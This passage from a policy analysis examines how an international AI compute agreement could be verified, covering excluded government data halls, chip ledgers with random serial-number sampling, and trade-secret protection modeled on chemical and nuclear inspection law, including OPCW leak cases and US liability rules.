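Excluding the hall would also make the count in the rest of the campus less useful. Suppose distributors' records show that 200,000 chips went to the site and inspectors find 150,000. The operator would say that the other 50,000 are in the government hall, and they probably are. But the records and the inspectors' count would be the same if the operator had put 40,000 there and sent 10,000 to an undeclared building. US officials could check the hall, but a foreign government would have to trust what they reported.

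An excluded hall leaves much the same gap as a hidden room, although its existence is known. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes design checks to rule out hidden rooms, and these checks, which the IAEA already uses, suggest a partial remedy for excluded halls. Inspectors could visit a new hall before any secret equipment arrived and record its floor space, cooling and power supply. A hall with a 75-megawatt supply cannot run many more than 50,000 chips of the kind in this example. Cameras outside the loading door could then record how many racks went in and out.

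The power limit would become less useful over time, because newer chips do more calculations for each unit of electricity. It would also limit how much the hall could compute without showing what it computed. Still, a government might accept it more readily than a visit, because inspectors would not enter the hall once secret work began.

Inspectors could also confirm that no fast cables connect the excluded hall to the other three. This should be easy for top secret work, which has to stay off outside networks anyway. The check would stop the AI developer from adding the government's 50,000 chips to a run in its own halls, though the government hall could still do a large run by itself.

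### Site, hall or information

The drafter of a compute agreement could define the exclusion in three ways. The table applies each of them to the example campus.

| What is excluded | Chips inspectors cannot count | Monthly computing outside the agreement's checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole site | 200,000 | 5.2 × 10^26 operations | One government tenant exempts all the commercial ones |
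| The government hall | 50,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 operations | The hall can hold prohibited runs or explain missing chips |
| Sensitive information only | None | Up to 1.3 × 10^26 operations, unless a meter covers the hall | Agencies may treat the chip count itself as secret |

Excluding whole sites is the simplest rule, and it works for a base used only for military work. At a commercial campus, it would reward the operator for finding a government customer. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could offer an agency a few hundred cheap chips and gain an exemption for 100,000 of its own. The 2006 act largely avoids this problem because it bans declaring only Defense and Energy Department sites, which normally do not include private campuses.

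A rule that excludes whole halls works for dedicated government regions, where one agency or a group of agencies has the building to itself, but not for a shared hall, where a federal agency may use 2,000 chips in the morning and a film studio may use the same chips in the afternoon. Excluding the shared hall would exempt thousands of private customers, and excluding only the agency's chips would be impossible because they change by the hour.

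In data halls that the government shares with other customers, the only workable exclusion is to withhold information. The operator would declare all the chips, and inspectors would count them. The usage records would identify every account by number instead of name, since leaving out only the government's names would show which entries were government work. If a numbered account's use passed the threshold for training runs, US officials would still have to answer questions about it without naming the agency.

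A rule that excluded information rather than whole sites could also apply to the dedicated government hall, but only if the agencies agreed that the number of chips there was not secret. They might not agree. The 2006 act forbids officials to pass on any information of direct national security significance about facilities associated with the Defense Department, and an intelligence agency could reasonably argue that this includes its total computing power. If a compute law copied that wording, officials could use the exclusion for information to exclude the whole hall without asking Congress. To prevent this, the agreement would need to list a few facts that no government could withhold, such as the number of chips and the monthly electricity use of every hall.

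The government could hardly hide the hall's existence. Satellites reliably find much smaller sites, and any foreign analyst who saw a register listing 150,000 chips at a 300-megawatt campus could work out that a quarter of the campus was missing. Excluding the hall can still keep secret what the government does there, and perhaps how much computing power the hall has.

### A rival with the same right

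American officials would probably judge an exclusion by the secrets it protected at home, but they would also have to decide whether they could accept the same exclusion in China. Unlike the IAEA protocol, a compute agreement between the two countries would almost certainly give them the same rights, and the Chinese government has more control over its cloud companies than the US government has over Amazon or Microsoft. If Chinese officials could exclude any data hall by calling it a security matter, American inspectors could not tell whether it held a military hospital's records system or a prohibited training run.

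If governments excluded a quarter of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, the same share as at the example campus, about 5 million would go uncounted, equal to the number in 100 of that campus's halls. Scher and colleagues mention that other agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities because of the danger they could pose. The excluded share could rise as a result, since an agreement that exempted military sites would then leave out most of what it was meant to verify.

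A power like section 307 would be the worst form of exclusion for both sides, because either government could close any building to inspectors at any time, and the other would find out only when it asked to visit. An exclusion written into the agreement would at least let each side know its size in advance. Negotiators could set a quota that let each country exclude a fixed number of chips and required it to declare the rest.

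The quota's maximum size depends on the training limit. With a limit of 10^26, which about 13,000 H100s could reach in 90 days, each side could keep a few thousand chips to itself without much risk, although a government could still pass the limit by running them for a year or two. The government hall on the example campus would alone hold almost four times a quota of 13,000 chips. With a limit of 10^24, even one small server room would be too large to exclude.

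Governments that wanted larger exclusions would have to accept some checks inside sensitive sites, as they have before. Scher and colleagues point out that the START I treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Members of the chemical convention must also declare their former weapons factories and open them to inspection, and they have declared 97. Those governments admitted foreign inspectors to military sites because they wanted access to the other side's. Training runs are harder to count than missiles, though, and inspectors in a secret data hall would be close to work unrelated to the treaty.

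The Senate would probably demand some exclusion for national security sites, as it did in the 1990s. Senators would have less reason to add a broad exclusion if the agreement already contained a narrow one, with a quota and a short list of facts that neither side could withhold. The President's negotiators could also cite India's law as evidence of how other countries respond to American exemptions.

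## Protecting trade secrets during the inspection

Most declared sites would not qualify for a national security exclusion, which keeps inspectors out of a building. Their owners must admit foreign inspectors, by consent or under a warrant, while protecting their recipes, designs and customer records. American chemical companies have done this since 2000 with simple methods, such as covering a machine or planning a route around it. The same methods would suit a visit to count chips, but would help much less if inspectors wanted to know what the chips had computed.

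### From the briefing to the signed findings

Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules require the company to give an opening briefing of up to three hours. It must cover safety, the site's layout and boundary, the declared business, a simplified diagram of the process, and all scheduled chemicals on the site, including undeclared ones. The company may also raise concerns about confidential information and propose an inspection plan. BIS considers a thorough briefing the key to a successful inspection, because the company can suggest how to show that its declared figures are accurate with the least disruption.

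Inspections can last up to 24 hours at most plants and 96 hours at plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, counted from the end of the briefing. The leader of the US host team must consult the company before extending the time limit. For Schedule 1 plants, an agreement for each site sets the length of routine inspections.

Inspectors next tour the whole declared site, on a route that the company and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) plan in advance to avoid sensitive areas. They look for signs that a plant makes warfare agents. BIS gives companies a list of such signs, which includes armed guards, guard dogs, emergency shelters, blast protection and clinics equipped to treat exposure to nerve agents. Ordinary American plants often have some of these features, so BIS recommends that companies explain them before inspectors ask. Inspectors may take photographs in the declared plant.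 After the tour, they may look at the rest of the site only to clear up an ambiguity.

The records review is the most detailed part of the inspection. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors ask for a "material balance" covering the past three years and the current year to date. For production, the opening inventory plus the amount produced should equal transfers plus the closing inventory. The company has to explain any gap, such as one caused by waste or residue left in drums. Inspectors trace the annual totals to the summary sheets, then check the totals against individual batch records they choose. At other plants, spot checks of production logs or utility reports are usually enough. Unless the company agrees otherwise, the records stay on site and inspectors return them when the inspection ends.

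The meeting to review the inspectors' draft findings must end within 24 hours of the inspection. The company can use it to find any trade secrets in the draft before the two team leaders sign. When the final report arrives, the company has at least seven working days to send BIS its comments.

### Who decides what inspectors may see

The FBI agent who must accompany the inspectors is presumably there to watch for spying. The CWC Implementation Act also requires the government to keep its own team as small as possible. The host team's leader decides whether a request to see an area, item or record is reasonable. The BIS rules limit every inspection to its stated purposes and require inspectors to use the least intrusive methods that achieve those purposes.

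The *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* describes company staff as "de facto" members of the host team, but only federal employees can negotiate on behalf of the United States. A manager who objects to a request from inspectors therefore has to persuade the team's leader, who also has to make sure that the country meets its treaty obligations. At a data center, the leader would need engineers on the team to judge, for example, whether inspectors had to see a network diagram to count chips.

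Congress listed data that inspections may not cover, which leaves the host team fewer decisions to make. The U.S. Code provisions for chemical plants and nuclear locations are nearly identical. The last column of the table below applies them to a data center.

| Data out of bounds | Exceptions | What it would cover at a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Financial data | Production data (nuclear act) | Billing records, including chip-hours sold |
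| Sales and marketing data | Shipment data | Customer contracts, but not chip deliveries |
| Pricing data | None | Prices paid for chips and charged for computing |
| Personnel data | None | Staff files and perhaps door-access logs |
| Patent data | None | Unpublished applications for cooling or chip designs |
| Environmental, health and safety compliance data | None | Generator logs and some energy reports |
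| Research data | Research reported on forms AP-3 and AP-4 (nuclear rules) | Training code, experiment logs and probably training data |
| People and vehicles entering, and people and their private cars leaving | Chemical act only | Staff who might carry storage devices |

Both lists have an exception for anything "required by" the treaty. Under the nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the host team's leader may allow access to one of these records after hearing from the company and consulting the rest of the team, but only if access is appropriate and necessary for the purpose of the visit.

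If a compute law copied the list of data closed to inspectors unchanged, they could not see some of the most useful records. A cloud company's bills are financial data, but they are also the best existing evidence of how many chip-hours each customer used. The nuclear act avoids a similar problem by leaving production data open. A compute law could do the same by defining chip-hours and electricity use as production data, while keeping prices and customers' names closed.

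### Shielding what inspectors do not need

The Bureau of Industry and Security's handbook suggests that companies protect secrets during an inspection by blacking out irrelevant information in records, removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, limiting how many inspectors enter an area, and letting inspectors choose samples at random instead of seeing everything. Companies can also "hide in place", which means leaving a sensitive item where it is and planning the route and presentation so that inspectors don't notice it. This can work better than a cover, which may draw attention to the item.

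The government treats information as confidential only if the company has identified it to the host team. That makes sense at a chemical plant, where the manager knows which valve settings a competitor would like to see. But on the example campus, the operator would not know which of the AI developer's files were sensitive, and the cloud customers might not hear about the visit in time to identify their own. A compute law should therefore treat everything that belongs to a customer as confidential unless the customer says otherwise. The developer should also have its own representative at the briefing and on the tour of its halls.

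Chemical samples receive the most protection, since a laboratory can learn a lot from a few drops. They cannot be sent to laboratories abroad, and the rules let the owner decide whether company staff, the inspectors or someone else takes the sample. Analysis may only check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, unless the parties agree otherwise after consulting the company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Samples* rule, the company in a challenge inspection can give the sample to the host team's leader, who then releases it to the inspectors.

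At a data center, the equivalent of a chemical sample would be a recorded portion of the computing, such as an hour of a training run. Two of the rules for chemical samples would transfer well. The recording could stay in the United States, and the test could be limited to a single question, such as whether the run matched its declaration.

Companies that want more certainty can ask for a facility agreement, which must list the areas, equipment, computers, records, data and samples that inspectors may and may not examine, and set out notice procedures and timeframes. The treaty requires these agreements for Schedule 1 facilities. It also required them for Schedule 2 plants unless the owner and the OPCW agreed that one was unnecessary, but in 2011 the treaty's members agreed to decide case by case. Owners of other plants may request one. Only two agreements have been requested and approved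 for US facilities.

Part of the reason is that no American company makes enough Schedule 1 chemicals to need a facility agreement. Other companies apparently found the general rules adequate for a visit that might happen once in 20 years and last a day. Hyperscalers would probably want agreements much more, because they would face more frequent visits and the same questions about cables, cooling and customers at every site. Since a company tends to build many similar halls, it could negotiate one template and attach a short annex for each campus.

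### Managed access at nuclear sites

The nuclear regime uses many of the same shielding methods but gives them a firmer legal basis. Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol (IAEA, 2026) lets a government ask for managed access, which lets inspectors do their work while sensitive items stay hidden. The government may use it to stop the spread of information that could help others build weapons, to meet safety and security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. But the IAEA must still be able to do what it needs to provide "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

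The United States and the IAEA also agreed on a list of acceptable measures when they concluded the protocol. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the list includes removing papers from offices, covering displays and equipment, logging off computers, limiting instruments to the purpose of the visit and, in exceptional cases, admitting only one inspector to an area. The list has an advantage over the handbook's advice to chemical companies because the IAEA itself has accepted it, so an inspector who finds a covered screen has less reason to suspect that the company is hiding a violation.

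When it files its declaration, a government can also name the places where it expects to use managed access. A data center operator could do the same in its chip register, so that inspectors would know before they arrived that they would not see the control room, for example.

Under the managed access rule in the eCFR, the host team applies measures to protect trade secrets as needed. If these measures prevent the inspectors from achieving their aims, the team must make every reasonable effort to find another way. Inspectors also need the host team's consent to remove or transmit any document, photograph or sample. BIS allows only an hour for the briefing at a nuclear visit, so the company has less time to explain what it has covered and why.

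At a data center, the operator could cover customer labels, screens and unusual cooling equipment without affecting a chip count. Cables would be harder to conceal. If the agreement limited the speed of the links between chips, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow, inspectors would have to see the layout of those links, which is a valuable design secret. Under the "credible assurance" test, the operator could not cover the cables but could show the cabling of only a few racks, which the inspectors would pick at random.

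### A chip ledger

BIS's material balance converts easily into a ledger for chips. Suppose the example campus began the year with 200,000 accelerators, received 12,000 more and removed 7,400. It should now have 204,600:

200,000 + 12,000 = 7,400 + 204,600

Chips are easier to account for than chemicals because they come in whole units with serial numbers and aren't lost to evaporation or left as residue in drums. Inspectors could compare the 12,000 receipts with distributors' shipment records. For each of the 7,400 removals, the operator would show that the chip was moved to another declared site, returned to the manufacturer or certified as destroyed.

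The operator would need to update the ledger daily instead of reconstructing it before each visit, because hardware in a large cluster fails often. Using figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips, though technicians can fix many of them without replacing a chip.

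Electricity use provides a rough check on the total number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing a site's expected power draw with its actual draw to look for undeclared chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 204,600 chips would need 307 megawatts, slightly more than the campus's supply, so the operator would have to show that some were spares or ran below full power. But a 1 percent error in this calculation would be about 3 megawatts, enough to power 2,000 chips, so inspectors would have to look at the chips themselves.

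Inspectors would not need to check every entry in the ledger. If a fraction p of the entries are false and inspectors check k entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose 1 percent of the entries are false, which is about 2,050 chips. If inspectors check 300 serial numbers, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The size of the campus makes almost no difference, so the same 300 checks would work at a site with a million chips.

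Whether 300 checks are enough depends on what the agreement restricts. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry at the example campus, assuming chips as fast as the H100.

| False entries | Operations those chips could perform in 90 days | Serial numbers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 10^26 | About 46 |
| 2,050 | 1.6 × 10^25 | About 300 |
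| 130 | 10^24 | About 4,700 |

With a training limit of 10^26 operations, inspectors could finish their checks in a few hours. With the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24, they would have to detect a discrepancy of about 130 chips, which takes 15 times the 300 checks in the example.

Inspectors would also have to sample from both the ledger and the halls. If they pick serial numbers from the ledger and look for those chips, they can discover that the operator has moved some to a secret site, but they can't find undeclared chips, which have no ledger entries. To find those, they would have to choose random positions in the halls and check the serial numbers there against the ledger.

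Inspectors may have to pull out a server and open it to read a chip's serial number, because the operator controls the software that would otherwise report it. If a team needed 15 minutes per chip, five teams could check 300 chips in 15 hours, within the 24-hour limit for most chemical plants. Checking 4,700 chips would take 13 teams, working around the clock, almost all of the 96 hours allowed at a Schedule 2 plant. Reading all eight chips in each opened server would add little, because an operator hiding chips would probably hide whole servers.

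Seals could make repeat visits much faster. The Additional Protocol lets IAEA inspectors apply seals and other tamper-revealing devices at some locations. If inspectors sealed each server after checking it, the next team would only have to confirm that each seal was intact and its number matched. But technicians would break a seal whenever they opened a server to repair it. With 96 failures a day, even if only one in five required opening a server, they would break more than 1,700 seals in 90 days. The operator would have to log each broken seal and set the server aside for a fresh check.

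Neither side should choose the sample alone. An operator that knew the choices in advance could correct those ledger entries, and an inspector who chose alone could steer toward a rack that a competitor wanted to see. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a method, for a different purpose, that would solve this. Each side commits to a secret number, both reveal them, and a computer combines them into a random result neither side can control. The operator should file the ledger before the draw so that it cannot change an entry afterwards.

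A single false entry would not prove a violation, because a technician may have mistyped a number. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, as they do when a chemical balance doesn't add up, and could draw a second sample from the same hall. The operator would reveal little, because inspectors would see a few hundred opened servers and a list of serial numbers, but no code, customer names or models.

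The ledger would verify the number and location of the chips, which is the least revealing of the three levels of information requested in compute proposals.

### Why workload checks are harder

To check a training run, inspectors would need the kind of information that Congress excluded. At most chemical plants, research takes place in a separate laboratory and has little to do with whether the production figures are right, but at an AI developer the training run is the research. The code, settings, data and record of how the model improved are all arguably research data, and they are also the evidence of how big the run was and what method the developer used.

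If a compute law copied the exclusion, a developer could refuse to show almost everything about a run, and the host team's leader would have a strong reason to agree. The phrase "unless required by" would help only if the agreement clearly specified what it required. A general duty to let inspectors verify compliance would leave a US official to decide, during a visit, whether a foreign inspector could read a company's most valuable code. A drafter should settle this in advance by naming the records that inspectors may see.

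The nuclear regulations let inspectors see research data that the company has already reported. A compute law could start from the same rule. It could open the basic facts of any declared training run to inspectors, such as its dates, data hall, number of chips and total operations, and keep the rest closed.

This would protect the developer but give inspectors little to test. A developer could declare a run of 8 × 10^23 operations, just below the MIRI limit, when it really used 3 × 10^24, and then produce a summary that matched the false declaration. Meters and usage logs might expose a difference that large if the run had a hall to itself, but not if the hall was also serving customers. To be certain, someone would have to examine the code or repeat part of the calculation. Covering the code, as a chemical company covers a machine, would hide the evidence inspectors need.

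Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are even more sensitive. A chemical inspector who remembers a reactor's temperature has learned one detail of a process that still needs a factory, while someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. A one-terabyte model fits on a memory card, so requiring inspectors to return all records at the end of the visit would be weak protection. But checking a training run by repeating a slice of it requires the weights as they stood at the start of that slice, so the check would have to run on a machine that could read the weights without revealing them to the inspectors.

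### Checking work without reading it

Researchers have made progress on such checks, mostly for commercial customers who want to know that a cloud company ran the model it promised. As of late 2026, none of the methods is ready for rival governments to use to verify each other's frontier training runs.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording traffic but leaving the recordings with the operator. Inspectors receive only hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data and that nobody can turn back into the data. They can later pick some hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to the secure cluster that re-runs the work. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

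The design also protects the operator from the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical cable to the inspectors sends the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. Each side can check the other's equipment this way, and neither has to trust a chip the other supplied.

The main weakness is that an operator could hide data in a language model's answers, because a computer that repeats the same request may produce slightly different text. The paper estimates that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. That is a worst case, in which the operator controls every answer, and software that makes answers exactly repeatable could reduce the leak. The device is still a design. It would also make it hard to remove the results of a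 secret training run, but it would not prevent the run.

Some researchers use zero-knowledge proofs in place of a secure cluster. These proofs show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that can prove that each step of a training run used the data and weights the developer had committed to, and combine those proofs into one certificate. An inspector could keep the certificate without seeing the model. The easiest case is fine-tuning, where a developer adjusts a small add-on to an existing model.

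The usual cryptographic proofs are too slow for large runs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that they take hundreds of seconds to prove a single answer from a model with a billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. In the paper's own method, the computer commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals a few randomly chosen entries, which cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds. This proof is statistical. The revealed entries also come from inside the calculation, so a developer might worry about what they disclose over thousands of checks.

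Proofs that require less computation can also certify a result instead of every training step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* mentions a proof that a stored model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation required does not grow with the length of the training. Such a proof could suit an agreement on model capabilities, but it would be little use for a cap on training size because it does not show how many operations the developer used.

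Confidential computing is the closest to everyday use. It runs a program in a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner cannot read. The processor can sign a statement identifying the code it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft runs a language model service this way and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model and software. Anthropic has published a similar approach that also protects customers' prompts and the model's answers.

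*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning. The operator records hashes while training the model. Later, a protected environment loads the weights for one block of the model at one stage of training and checks them against the hashes. It then repeats the calculations and compares the results, allowing for small numerical differences. The outcome is a pass or a fail, which would meet a treaty inspector's needs without disclosing more than a developer would want to share.

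These methods assume that both sides trust the processor's maker, as a bank renting a cloud server reasonably can. Chinese inspectors would have much less reason to trust an American chip's signed statement about an American company, and the same would be true of American inspectors and a Chinese chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with relying on features built into chips. It suggests using small clusters that both sides have physically secured, but the technology to detect code written to fool a partial re-run does not yet exist.

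None of these checks covers undeclared work, so inspectors would still need the ledger, the meters and an account of the campus's total capacity. A drafter could allow for these checks without requiring them now. The Additional Protocol lets IAEA inspectors use "other objective measures" beyond those it lists, once a technique has been shown to be technically feasible and the agency's board has agreed to it. In the United States, the BIS rules also require the government's agreement. A compute agreement could begin with the chip ledger and add workload checks in the same way. The US statute would then have to say that a newly approved check counts as "required by" the agreement. Otherwise, the first developer to face one could argue in court that its training records were still research data.

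## Protecting information after it is disclosed

After an inspection, the company no longer controls every copy of its information. BIS keeps the declaration and its own records of the visit. The State Department sends the declaration to the OPCW in The Hague, which stores it with the inspection findings and shares some of it with other member states. Congress could punish American officials who leaked the information but had much less control over everyone else who received it, so it made the US government financially responsible for what foreign inspectors take or disclose.

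### What counts as confidential

The U.S. Code defines confidential business information under the chemical treaty as trade secrets, or commercial or financial information that is "privileged and confidential". Its examples include chemical structures, plant designs, operating methods, the type and quantity of chemicals that a plant uses or makes, and any sale or shipment of a chemical. The definition also includes data that inspections normally may not cover, such as prices and research. Most of a company's declaration is therefore confidential.

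The U.S. Senate used only the general phrase in its 1997 conditions, and Congress added the detailed list a year later in the CWC Implementation Act. The list matters because people can dispute what the general phrase covers. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least when the government has promised secrecy. A hyperscaler that had announced a cluster's size in a press release would probably lose protection for that number.

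A compute law would need its own list of protected information, covering chip numbers, network layouts, meter readings, usage logs, customers' names, code, training data and model weights. The chemical definition is worth copying in one respect, because it covers information obtained through an inspection on US territory, whoever owns it. A similar definition would protect a foreign customer whose files inspectors saw in the example campus's cloud hall.

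### Who in the United States can see it

The CWC Implementation Act exempts confidential business information from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The exemption has several exceptions:

- **The treaty.** The government must give the OPCW and other members what the convention requires.
- **Congress.** A committee with jurisdiction can obtain the information if its chair or its senior minority member asks in writing. Members and staff may not pass it on unless the law allows it.
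- **Law enforcement.** Other federal agencies can receive the information to enforce the act "or any other law". Parties can also use it in legal proceedings, with as much confidentiality as is practicable.
- **The national interest.** The government must release anything that it decides is in the national interest to release. It normally has to give the company 30 days' notice and a hearing if the company objects, but it can skip the notice for reasons of national security or law enforcement.

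Congress kept the Environmental Protection Agency out of chemical inspections, but the law enforcement exception still lets the agency receive the resulting information to enforce pollution law. If a compute law used the same wording, antitrust and privacy regulators could use a data center's declarations. Authors suing an AI developer over its training data might also argue that their case is a "proceeding" in which the records are relevant. Drafters could prevent these uses by limiting the exception to enforcement of the compute law and a short list of serious crimes.

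BIS does not publish the information in declarations. The *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* describes keeping it in a database on a closely restricted part of the Commerce Department's network that has its own firewall.

A current or former US official who knowingly leaks protected information faces up to five years in prison, a fine and forfeiture of property. The general law against federal employees disclosing trade secrets sets a maximum of one year. The five-year maximum also applies to OPCW employees, but they have immunity for their official acts unless the head of the OPCW waives it.

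The Additional Protocol Implementation Act protects disclosed information in a single sentence, which exempts anything the government receives under the act or the protocol from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. This exemption is broader than the chemical one because the company does not have to show that the information is secret. But the sentence does not limit sharing within the government, require notice to the company or set a prison term for wrongful disclosure. It also does not forbid an agency to publish the information on its own initiative. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that exemptions of this kind allow an agency to refuse a request but do not require it to. General law still protects trade secrets.

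That is probably enough for nuclear forms, which contain little more than a company's name, location and output. A chip register would be more sensitive. It could combine the nuclear act's blanket exemption with the chemical act's notice rules and prison term. The blanket exemption would spare BIS from arguing over every entry.

### What the OPCW keeps and passes on

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the treaty, is meant to keep secrets from leaving the plant. Inspectors may take away only the minimum information they need, and may not record anything they learn by accident that is unrelated to compliance. Photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant. Staff in The Hague see only what their jobs require and sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared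 to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) has three levels of classification. "Restricted" is for information whose release would harm a government's or company's interests, "Protected" is for information that could cause substantial damage, and "Highly Protected" is for information that would cause serious damage. Customer lists, process diagrams and samples usually belong in the top level. The government that supplies the information chooses the level, so an American company depends on US officials to choose the right one. Inspectors must treat sensitive information that has no label as Highly Protected.

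Even the highest classification does not prevent the OPCW from sharing information with other governments. The treaty entitles members to the data they need to be confident that the others are complying, including annual declarations. In 2025 the OPCW sent redacted declarations to 35 states through its secure electronic system, according to its *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). By April 2026, 69 states had registered to use the system, and 42 of the 72 annual declarations received for 2025 had come through it. Diplomatic pouch, the traditional method, is slower and can delay inspection planning.

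If a compute agreement copied these rules, dozens of governments could learn how many chips an American company has and where they are. An agreement between only the United States and China would share this information with fewer governments, but one of them would be China, the government that American companies worry about most.

### When somebody leaks

If there is good reason to suspect a breach, the head of the OPCW must investigate. Current staff face disciplinary measures, and former staff can receive a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again or a loss of financial benefits. The head may waive a person's immunity only if the breach is serious, the investigation has established who was responsible, and someone has suffered damage. The employee can appeal.

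An appeal could conflict with a US deadline. If the OPCW does not waive the leaker's immunity within 270 days after the President reports a damaging leak to Congress, the Senate's condition on withholding half of the US contribution applies.

The annex states that the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. A government dissatisfied with an investigation can take the dispute to a 20-member Confidentiality Commission, but a company cannot do so itself. The commission appears never to have had a real case. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, told members that they would practise conciliation and arbitration on a mock dispute to be ready "if called upon".

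The best-documented leak from the OPCW concerned the 2018 attack in Douma, Syria. In May 2019 a website published an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found there, and critics used it to dispute the OPCW's official findings. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) blamed two former inspectors for failing to protect confidential information. One had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected files and exchanged drafts with them through a personal Gmail account. The other had kept discussing classified details with OPCW staff after leaving. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people, but the two inspectors refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website.

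The case is a useful test of the OPCW's safeguards, although no company's secrets were involved and the inspectors' supporters see them as whistleblowers. Both inspectors were experienced former team leaders who had signed secrecy agreements, yet the most sensitive category of file got out on a USB drive. The OPCW responded with more training and a review of its rules.

Governments have also tried to break into the networks of the OPCW, which holds industrial secrets from around the world. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped a team from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, that was targeting the OPCW, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The team had parked a car next to the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for attacking wireless networks. The OPCW (2018) said it had seen more cyber activity since the start of that year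 and had taken measures against it. The European Union (2021) later agreed to support basic precautions at the OPCW through a project to modernise its computer systems, tighten control over accounts with special privileges, and separate its most important networks.

The IAEA has a similar duty under its Model Additional Protocol, which requires a strict system for protecting commercial and industrial secrets, but its record is also mixed. In 2012 hackers took contact details of outside experts from an old IAEA server and posted them online. In 2022 press reports based on Israeli intelligence material said that Iranian officials had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the 2000s and used them to prepare for the agency's questions. If that is right, the inspected government knew some of what its inspectors knew, which is more dangerous for verification than a leaked trade secret.

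None of these incidents is known to have exposed an American company's secrets.

### Suing the United States for an inspector's leak

A chemical company whose secrets leaked could not normally recover anything from the OPCW or from an inspector with immunity, so Congress let the company sue the US government instead. Under the U.S. Code, the government is liable if an OPCW employee takes a company's property, just as if an American official had taken it for public use. The company can also sue over torts (civil wrongs) such as theft of a trade secret. To allow these suits, the government gives up sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue it without its consent.

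A claim over leaked secrets would go through several steps:

1. The company tells the State Department that it intends to sue, at least one year before filing in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large claims for money against the government.
2. During that year, the State Department has to pursue diplomatic and other remedies. The year does not count toward the time limit for suing.
3. The company has to make a basic case that an OPCW official or inspector took or disclosed its information without authorisation. The court considers, among other things, how valuable and how available the information was, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.
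4. If the company succeeds, the government has to disprove the claim or pay.

The shift in the burden of proof is generous to companies, because they have no access to OPCW files and could rarely prove exactly how a secret got out. The government would also have trouble seeing those files, but it could at least ask for them as a member state.

The government can then try to recover the money. It may sue a foreign country that refuses to pay it back if the inspector was a citizen of that country acting on its behalf. American companies can sue foreign individuals and firms that received the stolen information.

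After a court holds the United States liable, an inspector responsible for the loss and any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak face sanctions for at least ten years. They lose access to arms sales, controlled exports and American bank loans, and the government must block their property. A country that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, including a ban on US landings by its state-owned airlines. The sanctions can end early if the offender repays the United States in full, and the President can waive sanctions on a country for national security reasons. The United States also bars entry to leakers, people who trade in the stolen information, and the spouses and minor children of either.

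No company appears to have filed a claim for trade secrets lost through an inspection. The President must tell Congress every year about anyone who makes such a claim, and about possible industrial espionage. The Commerce Department's 2025 filing takes its cost figures from those reports and mentions no claim, although a filing about paperwork would be unlikely to mention one. *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición de las Armas Químicas*, an article first published in English in 2015, found that the OPCW's immunities had led to almost no legal conflicts. Companies may have lost nothing, since inspectors see little and stay briefly, but a company also would not know if an inspector had memorised a secret.

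### Trade secrets as property

The right to compensation rests partly on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides approved. A law let the agency use the data to evaluate competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if it destroys their value by disclosing them.

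Whether the government had to pay depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data the company marked as a trade secret, so disclosing that data could be a taking. After 1978, the law specified what the agency could do with new data. Monsanto accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell its products, so the Court found no taking for that data.

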